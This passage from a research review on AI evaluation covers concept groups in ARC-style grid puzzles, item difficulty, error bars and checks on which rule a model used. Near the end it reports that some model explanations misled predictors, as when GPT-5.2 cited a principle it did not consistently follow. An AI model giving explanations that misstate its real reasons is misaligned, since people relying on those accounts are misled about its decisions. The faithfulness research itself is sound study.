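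Tasks with the same action might cluster because they look alike. Recolouring, for example, leaves every shape where it was. To test this, the team compared only pairs of tasks that were similar in layout, grid size, colours and number of changed cells. Under the strictest version of this control, the 73.4% result dropped only to 71.6%. A list of simple visual features, with no model, reached 60%. As far as these features capture how a grid looks, appearance explains some but not all of the clustering.

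The difference between action and concept results partly from how the labels are defined. Half of the 16 concepts are themselves actions, and for those the two labels give nearly the same result. The gap comes from the predicate concepts, such as "inside and outside", where a task's label specifies what to select but not what to do with it.

Mondorf and colleagues point out that all of this evidence is correlational. They found a pattern in the models' activity but did not test whether the models use it to produce their answers. One test would be to shift a task's internal state towards the "move" cluster and see whether the model starts moving objects instead of, say, recolouring them. They cite an experiment of this type on planning problems, in which changing QwQ-32B's internal representations gave causal evidence that they help it solve the problems. There is no equivalent experiment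 yet for the grid puzzles.

### Whether the human labels are the right ones

One task might be to remove whatever is inside the frame, another to recolour whatever is inside the frame, and a third to remove whatever is above the line. ConceptARC groups the first two together. Judging by the clusters, the models would tend to group the first with the third. Neither grouping is wrong, and people asked to sort the tasks might choose either.

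The models may still have some idea of inside and outside. The measure compares whole lists of numbers, so it reflects whatever makes the largest difference to the list. A model could represent containment well in a small part of its activity that hardly affects the overall distance. There is a hint of this in one of VARC's clusters, which contains tasks that expand the edges of objects. Within that cluster, the tasks that act on objects outside a region lie apart from those that act on objects inside a container.

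The choice of groups depends on the claim the score is meant to support. To claim that a model understands containment, a tester needs items that all involve containment but vary the action. If the model's success depends on the action instead, it will have uneven results within the group, such as solving most of the recolouring tasks but failing most of the extraction tasks. Each generated task comes with a record of its parts, so testers can sort the results by concept and by action and see which label predicts success better. They can then treat the human-labelled groups as a hypothesis and check it against the scores.

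Psychologists have long used factor analysis to check such hypotheses. They look at which items the same test-takers tend to get right or wrong together, and work out how many separate abilities would account for the pattern. This requires results for each item, which developers of AI benchmarks usually discard after calculating the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish these results, and offers an initial collection of more than 10 million answers by 444 models.

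A test's name can mislead readers about what it measures, as an example from AI safety shows. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied factor analysis to the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and found that three underlying abilities described the results better than one, two or four. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, were closely related. Despite its name, Do-Not-Answer was instead grouped with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the ability behind these two was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. The same analysis could show whether ConceptARC's 16 groups measure 16 separate abilities or fewer, but it would need far more than the ten models that Mondorf and colleagues tested.

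### Grouping existing items after the fact

Because writing new groups is slow and thousands of test items already exist, several teams have tried to sort the items of existing benchmarks into groups automatically. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe the ability each item calls for, without mentioning the item's specific content. It then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, clustered similar ones, and repeatedly split the clusters to form a tree, with broad abilities at the top and single items at the bottom. In the tree for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right in the group on calculating combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% in the group on using trigonometry to analyse geometric figures.

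Such a tree can also reveal faults in the benchmark itself. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a group on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. The group was nominally about inclusive and ethical communication, but it contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them over models that refused.

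Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, instead group test items using a model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at a time. Software gives each feature a label in words, such as "Historical date and time period formatting", and they call these features concepts. An item can belong to many concepts at once, to different degrees.

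For each item $i$, they measure how strongly concept $c$ is active on average while the model reads it, $s_{c,i}$. If $m_i$ is the model's mark on the item, its score for the concept is the average mark weighted by that strength:

$$\chi_c=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}.$$

Suppose a concept about durations is active on a benchmark's three items with strengths 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the model fails the first item and gets the other two right, its overall score is 67%, but its score for the concept is $0.2/1.0=20\%$.

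Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to five small open models. Across ten benchmarks, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did well on concepts related to programming and offering help, and badly on those related to politely declining requests. The method can also reveal what a benchmark leaves out. In SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compilers and computer security were among the least represented concepts, which fits the fact that none of its 12 software projects deals with either. The scores were stable when the team repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the items.

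A group of this kind is much weaker evidence of understanding than a handmade one. If a concept is active mostly on hard items, the model will score badly on that group whether or not the concept makes them hard. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem but have not yet corrected for it. Many of the concepts also have little to do with the benchmark's subject. The team used a language model to judge relevance, and between 5% and 35% of Llama's concepts were rated relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method also cannot find gaps where the model has no representation of the concept at all, and these may be the most serious ones.

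Sorting also can't make the items more varied. They weren't written to differ in everything except the concept, so one shortcut may work for most of them. Most are also public and may be in the training data. Sorting is better suited to finding where a model seems weak, or where a benchmark has no items, so that somebody can write a proper group.

### Handmade and generated groups

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a program could write interesting and varied tasks about a concept unless it already had a general understanding of that concept, which is what the benchmark was meant to test. ConceptARC at Scale avoids this objection more than it refutes it. People wrote the layouts, selectors and actions that the generator combines. They also decided which combinations express which concept, and inspected the results. The generator can express every original ConceptARC task as a program,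 but that is easier than inventing the task.

The stock of parts therefore limits how varied the generated tasks can be. Mondorf and colleagues sort these parts into 20 families of layouts, 15 of selectors and 28 of actions, which give enough combinations for 100 quite different-looking tasks per concept. But tasks that share parts are not independent, because a solver that can handle an unusual selector in one task will probably handle it in others. A hundred such tasks are better evidence than ten handmade ones, but less than ten times as good.

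Another weakness of generated items is that any regularity in the generator's output can become a shortcut, as the flaw in RAVEN's candidate answers showed. ARC-style tasks have no candidate answers, so they cannot have that flaw, but they might have others. In ConceptARC-100, a selector based on containment can appear only with a layout that has a container. A network trained on thousands of these tasks could learn to apply a rule about inside and outside whenever the input contains a frame, and would often be right. The ready-made models that Mondorf and colleagues used had presumably never been exposed to the generator's output, so this problem concerns future models more than the published scores.

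A generator can also extend a rule further than the demonstrations justify. *PotARCin* gives an example from the original ARC tasks. Each demonstration is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row. One published generator for this task keeps to that pattern. Another also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the one cell that differs from the rest. The wider rule is consistent with the demonstrations, but a solver has little reason to think of it, so a wrong answer on a wide grid is weak evidence of whether the solver understood the task.

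Handmade tasks can have such faults too, as the ambiguous tasks in ConceptARC show, and the errors are harder to repair in a set that is already in use. Once a handmade set is public, it also has no unseen tasks left, whereas a generator can supply new ones after a model has finished training. But if the model trained on earlier output from the same generator, the new tasks test only whether it can handle more tasks of the same kind.

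Using generated and handmade items together would make up for some of this. Odouard and Mitchell trained networks on RAVEN's generated puzzles and tested them on handmade ones. For ConceptARC, this would mean training a network on thousands of generated "inside and outside" tasks, then testing it on a few dozen new ones written by someone who has never seen the generator's list of parts. If people found both sets equally easy, a large drop in the network's score on the handmade tasks would suggest that it had mostly learned how the generator makes its tasks.

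## Grading difficulty and reading scores by group

Two models can each get half the items in an "inside and outside" group right but fail in different ways. One might solve every task with a single frame and fail whenever the grid holds a dozen nested frames. The other might fail about half the tasks of each kind. The first model probably has the concept but makes mistakes when it has to apply a rule across many steps or objects. The second probably lacks the concept and relies on something that happens to work half the time. Their averages are identical, so a tester can tell them apart only by knowing which items are hard and why.

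### Testing items on people

The most direct way to grade an item's difficulty is to give it to people and record how many solve it and how long they take. The ARC Prize Foundation has done this for the successors to Chollet's original corpus, and it now calls that corpus ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for a task from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles released in 2025. The second figure is uncertain, because Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds).

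For ARC-AGI-2, 407 people attempted candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions. Chollet and colleagues graded each task's difficulty by the share of people who got it completely right. They divided the evaluation tasks into public and hidden sets whose average human scores differed by no more than one percentage point. If a model does much better on the public set, easier tasks are an unlikely explanation and exposure during training is a more likely one. Such a gap on ARC-AGI-1 was harder to interpret because its public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the hidden ones.

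ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games, called environments, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Ten people try each environment, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them complete every level. A typical person would not score 100%, although the foundation describes the result as "100% solvable by humans". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments, which are meant to be easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who tried one environment completed it, only two of 14 completed another, and overall 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The two-person rule also lets in some very hard environments by luck. If only one person in ten can solve an environment, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will.

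Small panels also make the grades of individual items imprecise. With ten testers and a true solving rate of 50%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 16 percentage points. Pay can affect the grades too, because testers earned $5 for each environment they solved, and a few gave up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded those sessions, but a low solving rate may still be partly due to impatience.

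### Combining more steps

A designer can also set difficulty by the number of steps a task combines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, reports that over 90% of systems solved ARC-AGI-1 tasks with one simple, uniform change. Success fell to 40–60% on tasks that involved moving or turning objects, and below 10% on tasks that needed several steps of abstract reasoning. Difficulty rose steeply with the number of steps, although the best models now solve nearly the whole corpus. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps.

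ARC-AGI-2 combines rules more often. In one task, the solver has to cut out shapes and stack them at the side of the grid, and the colour of the outline determines which side. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, so the solver cannot place the fifth object before placing the other four. Later levels of ARC-AGI-3 similarly require players to combine what they learned in earlier levels. Its designers avoid games that only scale up a single mechanic.

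Adding steps to a task in a concept group can bring in other concepts. If an "inside and outside" task also asks the solver to count the objects inside, a wrong answer may come from the counting. One remedy is to test the parts separately. A model that selects the right objects 95% of the time and counts them correctly 95% of the time should do both correctly about 90% of the time, if its errors are independent. A score near 90% on the combined task is therefore expected, while a score of 50% would suggest that the model has trouble combining the two. Another remedy is to make the concept itself harder to apply, for instance with frames inside frames or a winding border, without changing the rest of the task.

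### Estimating difficulty from the results

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of solvers together. In a common version, the chance that a solver gets an item right is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-a(\theta-b)\big)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a$ determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. For a solver with $\theta=1$ and an item with $b=0$ and $a=1.5$, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. On an item with $b=2$ and the same discrimination, it is about 18%. If $a$ were 0.3, the two chances would be 57% and 43%, so the results would be weak evidence of the solver's ability. A value of $a$ near zero often indicates a faulty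 item, such as an ambiguous puzzle on which strong solvers do no better than weak ones.

A statistician estimates these numbers by finding the values that best fit a table of many solvers' results on many items. The fitted model also shows which results are surprising. If $a=1.5$ for both items, a solver with $\theta=0$ has about a 5% chance of solving an item with $b=2$ and the same chance of failing one with $b=-2$, so the chance of doing both is about 1 in 440. An AI model that repeatedly solves hard items while failing easy ones may have memorised the hard ones, although the difficulty scale may also be wrong for that model.

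The method needs results from many solvers, which a new handmade group seldom has. Its estimates also depend on which solvers took part. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider this a serious problem for AI, where new models constantly replace old ones. Standard versions of the method cannot predict results on an item that no solver has tried.

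### Rating items on fixed scales

Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each item demands, without testing anyone on it. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical or spatial reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale has a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings closely matched the levels that five people had settled on together.

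The team then ran 15 models on the items and plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To limit interference from other demands, they plotted an item at level 3 on the logic scale, for example, only if none of its other ratings was above 3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the items used for that estimate. Because the average depends on the mix of items, adding many more level-5 items would have pulled it below 40%, but the model's ability would have stayed at 4.3.

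The ratings also help predict which items a model will get right. A simple classifier trained on the ratings had an average AUC (the measure used in the X-ray studies) of 0.84 on items from tasks included in its training. The average fell to 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out, so the ratings are still useful on new material, though somewhat less so.

A later paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), tries to give the levels a clearer meaning by tying them to the share $p$ of the world's population that would solve an item, using the formula $L=-\log_B p$. If the base $B$ is 10, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the team asks a language model to extrapolate from the people who took existing tests. *Scales++*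 (2025) uses the demand ratings to choose smaller sets of test items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do.

None of the 18 scales measures a concept as narrow as "inside and outside", so they are more useful for checking an existing group than for writing one. If the hard items rate higher than the easy ones on spatial reasoning and about the same on everything else, the grading is sound. If they differ mainly in length, the group tests how well a model handles long items. At present this check would work only for items that can be put into words. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that the collection is mainly text and has too few items that test perception, long-range planning or tool use.

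### How much ten tasks can show

Grading a group divides an already small number of items into even smaller sets, so chance matters more. Take a group like those in ConceptARC, with ten tasks of three test grids each, and a model that gets 70% of the 30 grids right. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and its long-run value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{30}}\approx 0.084,$$

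or 8.4 percentage points, if all 30 results are independent. But the three grids of a task share a rule, and a model that misses the rule will probably fail all three. If the three always succeed or fail together, there are really only ten results, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/10}$, or 14.5 points. For cases in between, the statistician multiplies 0.21/30 by $1+2\rho$ before taking the square root, where $\rho$ is the correlation between grids of the same task.

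| Correlation between grids of a task | Standard error | Usual 95% range for a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.4 points | 54–86% |
| 0.5 | 11.8 points | 47–93% |
| 1 (always the same result) | 14.5 points | 42–98% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates this clustered standard error from the results by checking whether scores on items from the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for calculating error bars, notes that developers often leave them out.

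Even clustered errors are unreliable for a group this small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew the model's true success rate. With 100 independent items, the usual 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The usual formula also gives an error of zero when a model gets everything right. For independent items, they recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, an older formula without this flaw. The Wilson interval for a model that solves ten tasks out of ten is 72–100%, so a model with a perfect score on a handmade group of that size could still fail a quarter of similar tasks.

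When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for both and some of the chance variation cancels out. This helps, but not enough for a small group. If two models each score around 70% on ten independent tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is still 14.5 points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. To reduce the standard error of a single 70% score to five points, a tester would need 84 independent tasks.

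### Averages and all-or-nothing scores

A tester can average over all the test grids or give credit for a task only if the solver gets every grid right. With three grids per task, a model that solves every grid on seven of ten tasks and none on the rest scores 70% either way. A model with an independent 70% chance on each grid also averages 70%, but it gets all three right on only about 34% of tasks ($0.7^3$). Reporting both scores therefore shows more than either alone. On the generated ConceptARC tasks, Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of grids right but solved every grid on only 23.2% of tasks.

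Strict scoring is better at exposing a shortcut that works on only some grids, but it also penalises slips. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an item made of ten simple additions, which the solver passes only by getting every sum right. The item is harder than a single sum but requires no better understanding of arithmetic. They call this effect amalgamation and warn that it leads testers to underestimate ability.

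The strict score is more relevant to a claim about understanding, provided the tester knows how often the solver makes careless mistakes. ARC-AGI-2 used both a lenient standard and a strict one. A task passed the first screening if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids, but Chollet and colleagues graded its difficulty by the share of people who solved all of them.

### Difficulty that comes from the format

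An item can be hard for reasons unrelated to its concept. The generated "count" tasks, for example, may be hard because of how the answer has to display the total. A much-discussed case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models this puzzle and three others in increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, the models' success rate collapsed, which they interpreted as a limit on the models' reasoning.

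In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated these puzzles on their scales. The reasoning demands stayed around the middle levels, while the demands on length and some other non-reasoning scales varied widely. They concluded that the collapse came mainly from length. The same rule solves towers of seven and ten discs, but a tower of $n$ discs needs at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would therefore solve the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time.

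This calculation shows only that slips could produce such a collapse. A tester could also ask the model for a short program that prints the moves for any number of discs. A correct program would suggest that the model has a general method and that writing out the moves was the obstacle. However, the model might have memorised the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise.

How a model receives the grid can also matter, as it did for GPT-4 on ConceptARC's minimal tasks. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of models that take images on three sets of ARC-style visual puzzles. Manual inspection of the models' written reasoning traced about 80% of the failures to misidentified objects.

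Control items can separate these causes. For each grid size in an "inside and outside" group, the tester adds an item in which the solver only has to copy the grid. If a model's score falls from 90% on small grids to 50% on large ones, and its copying accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, grid size is the likely cause of both drops. If it still copies large grids accurately, the difficulty comes from applying the concept or from some other feature that the copying items lack.

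### Whether items that are hard for people are hard for models

Most of these grades come from people, directly or through scales that people wrote, but different things may be hard for models. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can solve very challenging university mathematics but fail at some basic arithmetic. For such a model, an error on an "easy" item is weaker evidence that it lacks the concept than the same error by a person.

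Romero and colleagues reply that people's and models' errors are correlated if the tester has a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on addition problems and anagrams in which models failed more often on problems that were harder by simple measures. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models are less likely to complete tasks that take a skilled person longer.

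This evidence concerns averages over many items, and a concept group has few. Human and AI difficulty also shouldn't be expected to agree closely on the ARC tests, because their designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Selecting for that difference weakens any link between the two.

Testers can check whether human difficulty grades predict a model's success before relying on them. If the model's success falls steadily from the items people find easy to those they find hard, the grades are a reasonable guide to that model, and its failures on the hardest items may well reflect a limit on how much work it can sustain. If success is unrelated to the grades, testers cannot draw that conclusion and have to look for what the failed items have in common.

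## Checking which rule a model used

A high score on a varied concept group makes it unlikely that a single shortcut produced all the correct answers. But a language model works out a new rule for each task from a few demonstrations, and it can settle on a different unintended rule each time. Extra test grids for the same task don't always reveal that the rule was unintended.

One ConceptARC task about overlapping shapes requires finding the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that encloses it). This rule fits the demonstrations because covered shapes have pieces missing, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also work on the task's other test grids. But it would fail on a thin cross on top of a solid square. When three leading models of the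 time received this concept group's grids as text, 71% of their rules that fitted the demonstrations missed the intended idea.

To check which rule produced a model's score, a tester can ask the model to state its rule or to use the same rule in several ways.

### Asking for the rule

Beger and colleagues took the first approach in an October 2025 study, which they have since revised. They gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model had one attempt per grid and had to return both the answer grid and a rule in words. The grids were given either as tables of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, or as pictures. In some runs the models could also write and run Python code. For comparison, the team used unpublished records from the 2023 ConceptARC study, in which people had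 seen pictures and explained their correct answers.

The team sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations without capturing that idea. A wrong rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest, and one person explained the rule this way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two in the list. The colour codes are arbitrary labels whose order has no meaning in the puzzle, but the rule happened to fit the demonstrations. The team therefore classed it as unintended, although it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, was wrong because it did not fit the demonstrations.

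With text grids and no Python, o3 solved 77% of the test grids, against 73% for people on their first attempt. With Python, its score was about the same, and the team compared the rules behind the correct answers:

| Solver | Test grids solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
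| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct answers. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. By this measure, o3's score on text inputs overstated its competence.

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify 19% of people's explanations, which were unclear or missing. If all of those people had used an unintended or wrong rule, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since only 9% of the explanations the team could classify were of that kind, but the data do not establish the size of the gap between people and o3. The 2023 study also did not collect explanations for wrong answers, so nobody can compare how people and models go wrong on these tasks.

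Classifying the rules also involves judgement. One team member classified each rule and a second reviewed the classification. To measure how much the judgements vary, four members independently classified 192 rules. On average, pairs of members agreed on 84.8% of the rules, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This agreement is high enough to support a difference as large as 27% against 7%, but not one of a few points between two models.

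With images, by contrast, judging the models by their answer grids alone would understate how often they could describe the intended rule. Using Python, o3 solved 29% of the test grids but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 6% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and nearly half of o3's answers contained such a visual error.

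A model may give the intended rule for a puzzle in one run and an unintended one in the next. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the overall shares of the three classes of rule hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54–56% of the grids.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

If a rule fits every demonstration, it is hard to say what the solver did wrong by using it. Beger and colleagues worry only that such a rule may not generalise.

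Their counts show that an unintended rule often fails on the test grid, even when it fits all the demonstrations. In the text version with Python, o3 solved the test grid about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. Gemini's figures were almost identical, at 95% and 54%.

This comparison is partly circular, because an answer counts as right only if it matches the intended rule. The 55% is how often the two rules happen to give the same answer, and a solver that used a different but equally reasonable rule would also lose marks.

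A fairer test is whether the rule gives the same result after changes that should make no difference to the puzzle. Gemini's rule for removing shapes fails this test, because it could remove different shapes if the designer swapped the codes for red and green.

Another of Gemini's rules, from the "inside and outside" group, turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classed this as unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells as a stand-in for containment. But being connected to the edge is a sound definition of "outside", and it works whatever the shape or colour of the frame. The rule is weak because it deals with cells instead of objects. Applied to a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the frame, it would remove the outer cells and leave the middle one. So the model had a usable idea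 of outside but not of a whole object, and knowing this is more useful than knowing that its rule was unintended.

### Whether people would take the same shortcuts

The models saw the grids as digits while people saw them as pictures, and digits suggest shortcuts that pictures don't. A person given the grids as tables of numbers might also notice that the larger number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have used high scores on these same tables of digits to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the rules show that this claim does not follow. The reply is sound but leaves open whether models are more prone to shortcuts than people in the same position.

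When o3 worked from pictures, 30% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, slightly more than when it worked from text. But o3 could use Python to convert the pictures into numbers, so the comparison is not clean. The team also did a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks fell by about 14 points when symbols such as # and % replaced the digits, which suggests that it too relied on the usual format.

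Researchers can also infer rules from people's wrong answers without asking anyone to explain them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from a program that solves an ARC task. A language model then proposed small edits to it, and the team kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person had drawn. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers they studied, which came from a collection of attempts by more than 1,700 people.

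The team then ran each of these programs on the task's demonstrations. In one example, a person seemed to have selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third. Such partial rules accounted for 20.9% of the mistakes the team could reproduce. Rules that fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer accounted for only 1.7%. By contrast, 52% of o3's wrong answers in the ConceptARC study came with an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations.

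The two figures come from different puzzles, and LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs close to the intended one, so they may have missed people's more unusual rules. Even so, the difference suggests that people seldom go wrong by finding a complete alternative rule. They more often stop checking too early or oversimplify. LeGris and colleagues found both habits in models' mistakes too, so taking shortcuts does not in itself distinguish models from people.

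### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

The rule a model states may not be the one it used to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct. It did in over 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 with text. However, a model could still have reached its grid another way and made up a matching rule afterwards.

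A stricter test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies of these two predictions, the measure is

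$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If it raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 20%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Their explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

But 5–15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

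Studies disagree on whether the problem lessens as models get larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says that asking for an explanation may change the decision itself. This could have happened in the ConceptARC study, in which models wrote the rule before the grid.

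None of this work used grid puzzles, but the prediction test would suit them well. A stated rule gives an exact answer for any new grid, so a tester could apply it to a dozen new grids and count how often the model's answers match. Until someone does this, a stated rule is useful but incomplete evidence. It is stronger evidence when it includes an odd detail, such as colour codes, because a model inventing a plausible story would be unlikely to mention them.

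### Knowing a definition without being able to use it

The second remedy relies less on the model's account of itself. It comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the idea that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal the error.

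They state this formally. An interpretation $f$ of a concept says which examples and definitions are valid, $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \text{ in } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly has the concept. This isn't guaranteed for a model, which might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word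 didn't rhyme.

To measure how common this is, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, now old, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The team doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

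*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this scaling for making the numbers look bigger. The post goes too far in halving all three rates, since Mancoridis and colleagues describe only the classification figures as scaled. Its more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline, and students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Such a student would pass the keystone and fail the test, as the models did.

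Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they found, and give examples. They also tried a stricter keystone that included several classification questions, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further classification questions. This supports their claim that the models' grasp was unreliable, but they did not test people, so they cannot show that only machines fail this way.

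They also tested whether models are consistent, by asking a model for an example of a concept and later asking the same model whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in only about 2%. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that consistency still varied widely. On medical cases, the more consistent models also repeated more of the errors that physicians had identified. A model can apply a wrong idea consistently, so testers also have to check its answers against the correct rule.

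### Five uses of one rule

Grid puzzles make that check easy because a short program can express the correct rule. In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell used this in *PotARCin*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use each ARC rule in five ways. Each test is a separate conversation in which the model sees the usual demonstrations.

1. **Define.** The model writes a Python program for the rule, which has to work on the demonstrations, the original test grid and a large set of further examples.
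2. **Classify.** It judges whether each of five new input-output pairs follows the rule, and has to get all five right.
3. **Generate.** It makes up a new pair that follows the rule.
4. **Edit.** It repairs a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
5. **Invert.** It receives an output grid and has to find an input that would produce it.

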